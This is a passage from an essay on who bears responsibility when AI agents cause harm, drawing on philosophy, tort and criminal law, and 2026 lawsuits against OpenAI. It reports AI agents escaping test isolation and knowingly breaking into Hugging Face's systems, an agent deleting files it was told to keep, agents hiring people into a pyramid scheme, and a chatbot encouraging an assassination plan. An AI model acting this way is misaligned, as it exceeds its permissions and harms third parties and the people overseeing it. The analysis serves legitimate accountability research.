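The artillery comparison shows that Sparrow doesn't rely on unpredictability alone. He grants that if the weapon's only problem were that it sometimes hit the wrong people, the officer might be responsible, as officers are for stray shells. His argument depends on the machine making the decision. He compares the machine to a child soldier. An adult who sends a child to assassinate someone does not control what the child does, even though sending the child might be more reliable than dropping a bomb from a great height.

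This case is an odd choice because most people would readily blame the adult for the killing, especially since the child is too young to answer for it. Sparrow worries that an officer might take the entire blame for acts he had no control over. We can avoid that by blaming him for what he did control, sending the weapon, but we then have to work out how much of what followed we can attribute to that decision.

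### Dogs and partners

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, thinks we already know how to assign responsibility for harm done by agents that cannot be blamed, because people have long used such agents. Farmers plough with cattle, and police use dogs to find drugs. When such an animal does harm, we ask whether the people who trained and used it took enough care. A trainer who sells attack dogs must train them well enough for the job, make sure that a handler can control them, warn buyers of the risks and check all this to a reasonable degree. The handler must also know the risks, keep the dog away from bystanders and do nothing to make it more dangerous. Köhler applies the same standards to the developers and users of AI systems, but would make them stricter because people have more control over an AI system than over a dog.

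He argues that it makes no moral difference whether the instrument is an agent. Suppose someone can reach a goal by using either a dog or a machine with a random element, and each carries a 5% chance of injuring a bystander. The choice between them doesn't affect how responsible that person is for an injury.

Köhler separates two things people might mean when they call an AI system unpredictable. They might mean that nobody can say what it will do at all. This is harmless in a strong chess program, whose moves no human can predict, because a chess move can't hurt anyone. But it is reckless to choose an armed robot to fight enemy soldiers knowing that nobody can predict how it will go about it, and the unpredictability makes the choice worse instead of excusing it. Or they might mean that the system is reliable but nobody can rule out harm, which is true of most useful instruments. Responsibility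 then depends on how likely and how bad the harm was and on what precautions people took. If everyone took due care and the risk was low, Köhler calls the harm an accident and sees no gap in responsibility.

This answers Matthias without disputing that learning machines are unpredictable. People can control whether they expose others to a risk even if they can't control the outcome.

The comparison with dogs gets harder to apply as goal hierarchies get deeper. A dog can do harm in only a few ways, such as biting someone or running into traffic, and its handler knows most of them. An agent with access to a firm's mail, accounts and files can do harm through any of them or by combining them. But an operator can revoke permission to delete files as easily as a handler can muzzle a dog. It is less clear that developers have more control than dog trainers do. A trainer generally knows what she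 has been rewarding, whereas OpenAI found out only after the break-in at Hugging Face that its training had rewarded similar conduct.

Köhler was responding to Nyholm (2017), who proposed in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that people and machines act together. On Nyholm's view, a self-driving car has *supervised agency*, meaning that it pursues a goal within certain rules while some authority can stop it or take over. He compares the passenger to an adult who robs a bank with a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and would step in with orders if necessary, so the adult is responsible.

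Köhler agrees about who is responsible but denies that the passenger and the car are doing anything together. Two people who happen to walk side by side are not taking a walk together, because they have no shared intention. Köhler considers several accounts of what a shared intention is. Margaret Gilbert holds that it places the partners under obligations, which only a moral agent can have. John Searle treats it as a basic biological phenomenon, which excludes computers. Michael Bratman's account is the easiest for a machine to satisfy. It requires each partner to intend that *they* do the thing, through plans that fit together, and to know that the other intends this too. But a car can do its job without meeting even those conditions, since it need only intend to reach an address while the passenger intends to use it to get home. Giving the passenger authority over the car doesn't make the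 trip a joint activity, because a joint activity with someone in charge still requires a shared intention.

Some current agents may come closer to Bratman's conditions than a car does, because they can represent what a user wants and revise their plans to suit her. Köhler leaves open the possibility that a machine could meet those conditions. But when an agent sets itself a harmful intermediate goal, its plans often stop fitting together with the user's. If a clerk has told an agent not to delete any tenant's records and it deletes them anyway, the two are not carrying out a joint plan at that step.

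Nyholm's practical questions still apply despite the objection. He asks who can start or stop the machine, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands, at least in outline, how it works. As Köhler remarks, anyone would ask these questions about an instrument. Both philosophers assume that somebody is supervising the machine, but an agent that runs overnight or produces work faster than people can read it often has no supervisor. On the instrument account, this excuses no one, because leaving an instrument unsupervised is also a way of using it, as when an owner leaves a guard dog loose in an unfenced yard.

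### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further than Köhler and argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, yet no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and the definition contradicts itself.

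The argument works against that definition but not against a weaker one, on which blame only *seems* called for. A tenant can coherently be furious about her lost photographs, look for someone who did wrong and find nobody. Still, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right that anyone who claims to have found a gap should explain why blame would be fitting. They suspect that people often conclude that someone must deserve blame just because the outcome was terrible. Sparrow encourages this by observing that a human who bombed the surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a young child is a better comparison than an adult, since neither the child nor the weapon is a moral agent, and nobody thinks blame is missing when we don't blame a young child.

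They also think that people overlook indirect blame. In one of their examples, a factory machine fails and injures a worker because the safety officers never put certain measures in place. The staff running the machine have an excuse, since safety was not their job. The officers are indirectly to blame, even though they were nowhere near the accident. Similarly, an engineer's negligence may cause a self-driving car to crash when nobody is driving it.

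Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose the term *control gap* in place of responsibility gaps. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral considerations and act on them. A machine that can't do this may still imitate it well enough for its job. A control gap exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, given the risks it poses to others. The letting agency's agent could delete any folder, but it had no substitute for a clerk's thought that somebody might need these photographs one day. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the people who design, build and regulate such agents have a duty to prevent or close such gaps.

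An advantage of this framing is that a control gap can exist before anything goes wrong. A firm that leaves one open has failed in its duty even if it has been lucky so far. If harm results, the firm is directly to blame for the gap and indirectly to blame for the harm. People can close the gap by improving the agent, or by giving someone enough understanding and power to intervene. They can also reduce how much moral control the agent needs. Regulators can do this by keeping drones away from built-up areas, and the letting agency could have done it by keeping deleted files for 30 days.

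Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that a control gap in an artificial agent results from a failure by the people behind the agent, and that these people are in principle to blame. But if no reasonable test would have revealed the gap, it is hard to say what they failed to do. The idea of a control gap helps to identify what needs fixing, but whether anyone is to blame for not fixing it depends on what they could have known.

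### The drunk driver and the jerk

Philosophers use the term *tracing* for holding a person responsible for a harm she couldn't control at the time because of something she did earlier, when she had both control and foresight. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) gives the usual example. Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too poor for him to avoid her. He is still responsible, because he had control over whether to get drunk and knew, or should have known, that drinking might lead to driving drunk and hitting someone.

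The example is a problem for Matthias, who dismisses statistical foresight in another footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But Dan also has only statistics to go on. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, and Dan cannot know in advance that he will hit someone tonight. If foresight meant predicting the particular event, he would have an excuse.

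Manuel Vargas argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that in many other cases that look suited to tracing, the person could not have known at the earlier time what would follow, and so did not meet the knowledge condition. We then have to give up tracing, revise the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we think.

Vargas's best-known case is Jeff, a middle manager who rudely and callously dismisses a group of long-standing employees. Jeff is now a jerk without thinking about it, but he became one on purpose at 15, after noticing that jerks seemed to do well with girls. Vargas expects us to agree that Jeff is responsible for how he treated the employees, that his character left him without control at the time, and that a 15-year-old could not have foreseen dismissing anyone. If all of that is true, there was no earlier moment when Jeff had both the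 control and the knowledge that tracing requires.

Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff lacked control when he dismissed the employees, since acting without reflection is not the same as being unable to act otherwise. Their main reply, however, is that what he could have foreseen depends on how we describe the outcome. The young Jeff couldn't have foreseen dismissing these particular people on that day, and could hardly have foreseen dismissing anyone. But he could have foreseen that if he became a jerk he would treat some people badly, and they think this is enough. Dan doesn't know whom he will hit, or where, either. Timpe (2011), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, also concludes that a closer look at the knowledge condition makes tracing much less problematic.

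Vargas anticipates the reply and suggests changing the story so that Jeff thought he was becoming "cool" and did not see the unpleasant side of it. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that he should still have expected to treat people badly. This is less convincing, because it is not obvious that a boy should see the harm in what he is doing if everyone around him applauds it.

The revised story resembles what can happen when a developer trains an AI system. A company rewards an agent for persistence and gets one that treats a prohibition as another obstacle. Like Jeff, the company thought of the trait under a flattering name. But a company has fewer excuses than a teenager, because it can test the agent in situations where persistence and obedience conflict, and it can read about what happened to other developers. Jeff is an adult when he dismisses the employees, so we can blame him for what he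 does then, whatever he knew at 15. But if the AI agent is not a moral agent, and we can't trace its conduct back to the developer or somebody else, nobody is to blame.

### This harm, this kind of harm or some harm

The reply to Vargas describes the outcome more broadly, and almost anything is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. Everyone who switches on an AI agent can foresee that something may go wrong. If that were enough, the knowledge condition would never excuse anyone, but requiring people to foresee the exact event would excuse nearly everyone. At the letting agency, the exact event was the deletion of one tenant's photographs before her dispute was settled, and the kind of harm was the loss of a file that somebody needed.

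Courts face the same problem when they decide who must pay. Owen (2009) quotes an English judge, Baron Pollock, who said in 1850 that nobody should be liable for consequences no reasonable person would expect. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords had to decide how closely those expectations must match what happened. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore and took one of the lamps. It fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of the boys fell in and was badly burned. The Scottish courts had rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen the explosion. The Lords allowed it because the workers should have foreseen that a child might be burned by a lamp, even though the burns came about in an unexpected way.

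The case concerns liability, but its reasoning also applies to blame, even if someone might reasonably demand more foresight before blaming a person than before making an employer pay. Foresight is relevant to blame because it gives people a reason to take precautions, and the kind of harm they foresee determines which precautions they have reason to take. If the workers had thought only about ordinary burns, they would have had reason to leave someone on watch, which would also have prevented the explosion. Similarly, the letting agency didn't need to think of the tenant's photographs, because anyone who worried about losing a needed file would have kept a backup, and that would have saved the photographs. Thinking only that something may go wrong doesn't give people a reason to take any particular precaution, apart from not using the agent.

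A person has foreseen enough if what she foresaw, or should have foreseen, gave her reason to take a precaution that would have prevented the harm. The lower the stakes, the more specific that foresight has to be. With Köhler's armed robot, a vague expectation of disaster is enough, since not using the robot is a reasonable precaution. A clerk working on a spreadsheet would have to foresee something more specific.

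People can still disagree under this test about what counts as one kind of harm. The Scottish courts thought an explosion was different from a burn. An operator might say that she expected her agent to make mistakes with files but never to search anyone's mail. Whether that excuses her depends on whether the same precautions would guard against both. Backups protect files but not the privacy of mail, while narrow permissions might protect both.

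Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven include such a requirement in their 2018 account of *meaningful human control* over autonomous systems, which has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks adopt meaningful human control as one way to close control gaps.

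People can apply this condition before any harm occurs, unlike tracing in the drunk driver's case. An operator can ask who in the firm understands what the agent can do with its permissions, and whether that person knows she will have to answer for it. If there is no such person, the agent is not under meaningful human control. Whoever decided to run it anyway may still be to blame if it does harm.

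### What depth does to foresight

A calculation with invented numbers shows how longer chains of goals affect what people can foresee. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 2% chance of choosing a means that the person who assigned the goal would forbid, and that the steps are independent, so that what happens at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance that the agent avoids forbidden means at all $n$ steps is $0.98^n$, so the chance of at least one is

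$$1 - 0.98^{n}$$

This comes to about 10% after 5 steps and 64% after 50. (The calculation counts every step, including those that sit side by side in the hierarchy, but deeper hierarchies usually contain more steps.)

Now suppose that a forbidden step can take any of ten equally likely forms, such as deleting a record or borrowing someone's password. A 5-step task then has 50 possible forbidden steps and a 50-step task has 500, each with a 0.2% chance of happening. Someone who tried to predict exactly what would go wrong in the longer task would almost certainly be wrong, but she could be fairly confident that the agent would do something she would have forbidden.

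Greater depth therefore makes it harder to foresee which departure will occur, but easier to foresee that one will. A person can more plausibly say that she could never have guessed the agent would read the administrator's mail, but less plausibly that she had no reason to expect any trouble. Matthias's argument depends on whether the particular behaviour can be foreseen, so greater depth seems to support it. For tracing, it is enough to foresee a kind of harm that people can guard against. Some precautions, such as requiring approval for anything irreversible or giving the agent no access that the task doesn't need, work against many kinds of harm at once, and people have less excuse for leaving them out when the task is longer.

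By the same arithmetic, a user who assigns one 5-step task can reasonably expect it to go well, but an operator who runs a thousand such tasks should expect a forbidden step in about 96 of them.

All of this assumes that an agent's steps are independent, which is unrealistic because they share the same training and the same task. Suppose instead that four tasks in five can be done by permitted means, and that the agent always uses them. The fifth can't, and on that task the agent has a 10% chance of choosing a forbidden means at each step. The average is still 2% per step, but the results are quite different.

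| Steps | At least one forbidden means, if steps are independent | At least one, if only one task in five is risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 20% |

In the second case, most long tasks go well, but the bad ones include about five forbidden steps out of 50. An operator who knows which tasks can't be done by permitted means can foresee nearly all the forbidden steps. Someone who looks only at the average will overestimate the risk in most tasks and underestimate it in the rest.

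Assuming independence also leaves out how one step can lead to another. An agent that has taken a password it shouldn't have can do things it couldn't do before, so the risk may rise as the task goes on. The risk may also fall, because the agent may notice its mistake and go back, or a person may catch it. The calculation also treats all forbidden means alike, though most would do little damage and a few might ruin someone. For these reasons, the 64% is not an estimate for a real system.

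### What a warning changes

If the steps were independent, one forbidden step would not change the chance of another in the next five, which would still be about 10%. In the example with one risky task in five, a single forbidden step shows that the task is one of the risky ones. The chance of a forbidden step in the next five is then 41%, compared with 8% at the start. Whoever sees that first step knows much more than she did when she assigned the task, and she can stop the task.

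A warning therefore creates a new choice, and that choice is often a better one to trace responsibility to than the earlier one. Suppose the letting agency's agent deletes a folder of unneeded letter templates in its first week, and a clerk restores them and tells the manager. A month later the agent deletes the tenant's photographs, which nobody can restore. When the agency bought the agent, perhaps no one there had reason to think it would treat unopened files as rubbish, but after the first week the manager did. She could have withdrawn its permission to delete files or started making backups, and by doing neither she decided to carry on. That decision came closer to the harm than the purchase did, she made it with better information, and it is easier to say who made it. Similarly, OpenAI's decision to resume its tests on 7 July, after agents had broken out of their limits, is a better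 place to look for blame than its decision to build the model.

A warning has to be of the right kind, though. If the agent had sent a letter to the wrong address in its first week, the manager would have learned to check its letters, but she would have learned nothing about her files. The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. If the clerk had restored the templates without telling anyone, the manager would have learned nothing. She might still be to blame if she should have asked clerks to report such things or checked the agent's logs herself.

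A firm can also be warned by what happened at another firm. After the first computer worms, for example, surprise was no longer an excuse for later ones. Matthias may be right that nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do the first time. By the third or fourth time, though, the people who run such machines usually know enough to take precautions, and how far they can be excused depends on the precautions they took.

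## When a later choice breaks the chain of responsibility

Someone who skipped an obvious precaution can still deny blame for the resulting harm by arguing that somebody else chose to cause it. Suppose a farmer leaves a loaded gun on a bench beside a footpath, and a stranger picks it up and shoots the farmer's neighbour. The neighbour would be alive if the farmer had locked the gun away, but most people would blame the farmer only for leaving it out. The stranger's choice is an *intervening act*, a later choice by another agent that cuts off an earlier person's responsibility for the outcome. If an AI agent's choice of an intermediate goal could be an intervening act, people who were careless in building or running the agent would be responsible for their carelessness but not for the harm.

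The best-known account of intervening acts is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under their rule, a person who creates a situation normally stops being responsible for what follows once someone who isn't working with him exploits it by a free, deliberate and informed act. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a fire. He has burned down the forest if an ordinary breeze spreads the fire, but if the flames are dying and someone else pours petrol on them, that person has burned it down. The forest would not have burned without the cigarette in either case, so the rule must depend on more than whether the man's act was necessary. Hart and Honoré think we trace an act's consequences through the ordinary course of events and stop at a deliberate human act or an extraordinary coincidence, as when a man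 knocks another man down and a falling tree then kills the victim where he lies.

An intervening act can excuse someone who foresaw the harm. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. Anyone could have foreseen the death, but the House of Lords quashed the first man's manslaughter conviction because the dead man was an informed adult who had freely chosen to inject himself. Without some rule like this, a shop that sells thousands of kitchen knives would share the blame for a stabbing, since it can foresee that one of its customers will eventually stab somebody. So an operator who should have foreseen what her agent would do may still have an excuse if the agent's choice counts as an intervening act.

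### The unlocked door and the poisoned apple

The rule doesn't protect people whose job was to guard against the act that occurred. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole the owner's jewellery. The thief's act was fully free, deliberate and informed, but the Court of Appeal made the decorator pay because he had to lock the door to keep thieves out. The farmer would be in the same position if he were guarding an armoury.

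The rule also doesn't protect someone who acts through an *innocent agent*, a person who does the physical act without knowing what makes it wrong. If a man sends a small child into a shop to fetch a watch he falsely says is his, the man is the thief. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites the old English case of Saunders, who gave his wife an apple he had poisoned. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of the child's murder.

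In the same case, Archer had advised Saunders to poison his wife and had got him the poison. The judges would not hold Archer an accessory to the child's murder, because Saunders had watched the child take the apple and let her eat it. They treated this as a new decision by Saunders, separate from the crime Archer had helped to plan.

### Free, deliberate and informed

Hart and Honoré use "free" to mean roughly that the person was able to choose and wasn't acting under threat, pressure or a duty. They don't require any deeper freedom of the will. An AI agent usually works without threats but under instructions, and a clerk who does exactly what her manager ordered hasn't made an independent choice. When the agent takes a step that its instructions ruled out, those instructions are no longer a reason to call its choice unfree.

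Training raises a more serious doubt. Sparrow compared programmers to parents, whom we don't blame for what their grown children do. But a man who spends years rewarding a boy for picking pockets can hardly excuse himself by saying the boy freely chose his next theft. Similarly, an agent's choice is a poor excuse for the developer to the extent that the harmful step comes from a habit the developer rewarded. OpenAI, for example, had rewarded this kind of probing before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agent's choice may be a better excuse for an operator or user who had no part in the training. Whether a choice is free enough to be an intervening act can therefore depend on whose responsibility is in question.

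An intermediate goal is deliberate almost by definition, since the agent adopts it as a means. But Hart and Honoré's rule concerns a second person who means to do the harmful thing, and much of the harm done by AI agents is a side effect. The letting agency's agent deleted a folder deliberately, but without intending to destroy a tenant's evidence. It is more like a stranger who accidentally sets off the farmer's gun while moving it to make room for his lunch, and the farmer should have expected that someone might handle the gun clumsily. By contrast, the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems meant to enter them.

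An act is informed if the person knows the facts that make it harmful. The letting agency's agent did not know that anyone needed the photographs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were wrong about the test's scorer, but that mistake was about whether the break-in would help them. A burglar who opens an empty safe makes the same kind of mistake, but he still knows that he has broken into someone else's house. Some of those agents wrote in their reasoning that nobody had authorised the attack. Their choice is about as close to free, deliberate and informed as any known choice by an AI system. The deletion of the photographs fails at least one of those conditions, and arguably two.

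Suppose it met all three. OpenAI would still have difficulty using it as an excuse, because the isolation from the internet was there to prevent the hacking agents from escaping, just as the decorator should have locked the door to prevent the theft. Similarly, limits on an agent's permissions exist because it might choose badly. The duty to guard against such choices therefore usually settles whether developers and operators are responsible, without anyone having to decide whether an AI system's choices are free.

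Users often have no duty to contain an AI agent. The clerk who asked for disk space had no such duty, and no means of containing the agent. If the agent's choice can count as an intervening act at all, she has the strongest case for being relieved of responsibility.

Hart and Honoré wrote about human acts, so one could object that the comparison doesn't apply to AI agents. If an agent is only a machine, its choice is more like the breeze than the petrol and does not break the chain of responsibility. That is true as long as the machine behaves in an ordinary way. But a coincidence, such as a falling tree, can also break the chain, even if nobody is to blame for it. A developer who agrees that its agent is a mere machine can therefore still argue that the agent's behaviour was a freak event, and the dispute then returns to what people could have foreseen.

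Calling the AI system an innocent agent doesn't avoid that dispute either. The man who sent the child into the shop is responsible for the theft because he wanted the watch stolen. The clerk didn't want anyone's photographs deleted, and the doctrine can't pass responsibility back to anyone when nobody behind the agent meant the harmful act.

A thief who tricks a firm's AI agent with false bank details on an invoice is just as guilty as if he had deceived a human bookkeeper. Because his choice is free, deliberate and informed, it may relieve the firm of responsibility for the loss, unless the firm had a duty to check new bank details. A firm that pays out other people's money probably has that duty, because this fraud is common.

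### When the AI agent hires a person

An AI agent can also set the goal while a person carries out the harmful act. Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, describes agents that hire people through online job platforms. On one such platform, RentAHuman, an agent offered in February 2026 to pay someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. The site shows that the arrangement is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is, because Krook treats it as a prototype and some of its users have called it a scam.

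In his main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The agent hires people to register a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. Each job looks harmless by itself, and some of the people hired may never learn the overall purpose. The user comes back weeks later and is shocked.

Krook argues that possibly nobody is criminally liable for this. The people hired are innocent agents if they didn't know about the scheme. The AI agent has no legal personality and, in law, no guilty mind. The developer didn't foresee the crime and the user didn't intend it. Krook takes from the older cases the principle that responsibility moves up from the person who does the act to whoever coordinated it. But innocent agency requires a guilty person further up. Here the coordinator is a machine that no court can convict, and the user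 above it only wanted to get rich.

What each person knew and intended makes the difference:

| | The hired person knows about the crime | The hired person does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **The user intended it** | Both are guilty, the user as an accessory or conspirator | The user is guilty and the hired person is an innocent agent |
| **The user did not intend it** | The hired person is guilty | Nobody has a guilty intention |

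A hired person who knows what he is doing has made a free, deliberate and informed choice. Being paid doesn't make it less free, and taking the order from a machine is no excuse. Krook adds that someone who suspects a crime and prefers not to ask may also have a guilty mind. The hired person's informed choice normally ends the responsibility of a user who didn't suspect a crime, but it doesn't clearly end the developer's if preventing the agent from commissioning crimes was part of the developer's job.

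The bottom right corner of the table is Krook's gap, which is narrower than it looks because it covers only crimes that require intention. Some crimes require only recklessness or negligence, and a civil court can order someone to pay for carelessness. A user who gives an agent a credit card and an open-ended instruction to make money, then doesn't check on it for weeks, may well be careless. Krook himself wants the law to make more use of recklessness and of liability without fault.

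An AI agent may commit a second crime in addition to the one its user intended. Krook suggests that the user is responsible for a bigger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as a possible outcome, but not for an unrelated crime that he didn't foresee. English law now requires more than foresight. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing an accomplice's further crime is only evidence of intending to help with it. A user who asks an agent to write a fraudulent advertisement and finds that it has also stolen passwords is in roughly Archer's position.

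Persuasion differs from hiring an ignorant helper because the persuaded person knows what he is doing. Hart and Honoré think he acts freely, for reasons the persuader gave him, and isn't made to act in the way a push makes someone fall. The law can hold both people responsible. If the persuader is an AI system, there is no human persuader to hold responsible. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was going to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied that this was "very wise". Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he did it, but reached no view on whether the chatbot was culpable and did not focus on the company's liability.

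Krook thinks that a human who had written those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts have accepted very slight encouragement. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime, and a chatbot that approves of nearly everything might not meet even a generous test of intention. Chail was still responsible for his own act. If anyone else was also responsible, it was for releasing or running a chatbot that would answer a man like him that way.

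A civil case in Florida raises the same issue. Survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and victims' families want OpenAI held liable for its chatbot's alleged part in the crime. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in November 2026 to dismiss their amended claims, arguing that established law doesn't recognise them. A gunman's decision to shoot is a very clear intervening act, so the plaintiffs will probably need to show that OpenAI had a duty to guard against it.

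### A defence that California has removed

California Civil Code section 1714.46, added by Assembly Bill 316, has governed intervening choices by AI systems in lawsuits since 1 January 2026. If someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system is sued over harm it allegedly caused, they may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

This stops defendants in civil cases from using an AI system's choice the way the farmer uses the stranger's, but it doesn't make them liable. Suppose the letting agency is in Los Angeles and the tenant sues. The agency can't defend itself by saying that the AI agent, rather than the agency, deleted the folder. But the tenant must still prove every element of negligence, or of whatever other claim she brings. The section also expressly lets defendants bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, and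 about the fault of "any other person or entity". The agency could show that the photographs were already unreadable, that no sensible firm would have expected the deletion, or that the developer had hidden a known fault.

The wording therefore does not cover intervening acts by humans. A firm whose AI agent paid a thief can still blame the thief, and a developer can still blame a hired person who knew he was committing a crime. A jury could presumably assign part of the fault to the thief or the hired person, but none to the AI agent.

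The forbidden argument will be hard to separate from the permitted ones. A defendant may not argue that the agent chose something by itself, but seems to be allowed to argue that nobody could have foreseen the choice, using much of the same evidence. Lawyers will have more reason to make this second argument as goal hierarchies get deeper. Under the section, they will at least have to discuss what people could have expected instead of how independent the machine was.

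### The suit over Hugging Face

On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused others to access them, which would break California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant". The case tests section 1714.46, which LASST cites to rule out the defence that the agents did it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

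LASST wants a court order and no damages. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to act after Hugging Face indicated that it would not. The computer-access law gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computers, and Hugging Face isn't taking part, so LASST is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law allows a claim based on the breach of another law if the plaintiff itself was injured. LASST says its injury is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public.

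Those staff chose to spend that time freely and knowing all the relevant facts, so under Hart and Honoré's rule their choice might seem to break the causal chain between the break-in and the injury. But in 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it diverted staff time to counter an unlawful practice that threatened its mission, as long as it wasn't just preparing a lawsuit. LASST's claim to have been injured is therefore plausible, though OpenAI can dispute it.

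The word "knowingly" in the computer-access law is a bigger obstacle. Section 1714.46 removes a defence, but LASST still has to show that somebody had the required knowledge. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges both that the agents themselves knowingly accessed Hugging Face without permission and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

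The agents' written reasoning supports the allegation about the agents. But the law normally treats a company as knowing what its human employees know, and a court would be taking a new step if it counted what a program "knew". That step would also be awkward for LASST, because the more the agents look like knowing wrongdoers, the more their choice looks like the sort that breaks a chain of responsibility. LASST can answer that an employer still has to pay when an employee knowingly does wrong, and that California has barred the defence anyway, but neither answer establishes that a program counts as an employee.

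The allegation about people avoids that problem but faces a problem of evidence. In American law, wilful blindness usually means that someone believed a fact was highly likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. Before July, OpenAI staff had seen agents get out of their test environment, and the company resumed its tests anyway, which may well have been careless. To show wilful blindness, LASST would probably have to prove that particular people thought an intrusion into someone else's computers was likely and deliberately avoided finding out. OpenAI connected its tests with the break-in only after the break-in was over.

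The order that LASST requests has the same weakness. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers or causing such access, including through AI agents, so it might not have covered this break-in if OpenAI didn't know about it. The order would be more useful against a future break-in, because after July nobody at the company could claim to be surprised. LASST also wants the court to forbid unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which might cover careless testing.

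Legal experts quoted in a New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express, expect the same two difficulties in other cases. They think a court could find a developer negligent if its agent hacks another company during a test, especially if the developer knew this might happen. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warns that negligence will be hard to prove when a model does something harmful for the first time, and that intent, which some crimes require, may be hard to prove at all. He sees "the possibility of victims without perpetrators". In the same article, an Australian official says that liability must trace back to the "intent of a person or a company" behind the agent. If liability always required that intent, nobody would be liable for many harmful intermediate goals, because no person intended them.

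### The states' suits

Florida's case against OpenAI is older and broader. In June 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued the company under consumer-protection law and the common law, and sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally for "reckless and willful conduct". According to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly released an unsafe product that makes self-harm and violence easier. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting at Florida State University. After a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, Uthmeier asked a Highlands County court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by an outside group.

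California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, which concerns conduct affecting a community or a large number of people. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents into other people's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, which does not mean there were 80 confirmed attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

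Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If he can prove that, he will have answered the foreseeability argument that section 1714.46 leaves open. The wrongful act in his nuisance claim is the way OpenAI ran its tests, so the claim depends less than LASST's main claim on whether anyone knew the agents were entering Hugging Face's computers. By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling on Florida's request or on either California suit, and every claim about what OpenAI's people knew was still an allegation.

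## Could the AI system itself be responsible, and would that relieve its makers?

In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents themselves acted knowingly. If an AI agent can knowingly do wrong, perhaps it can be to blame, and perhaps OpenAI is then less to blame. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Wasserziehr warns that treating AI systems as moral agents makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility. But a system could be a moral agent without its makers being any less to blame. And if a system can't be to blame, it doesn't follow that someone else must be.

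### What a moral agent needs

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for conduct produced by a process that responds to reasons. The process must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a regular and intelligible pattern, and must be capable of acting on them. It need not act on them every time, because otherwise nobody could be blamed for ignoring a reason.

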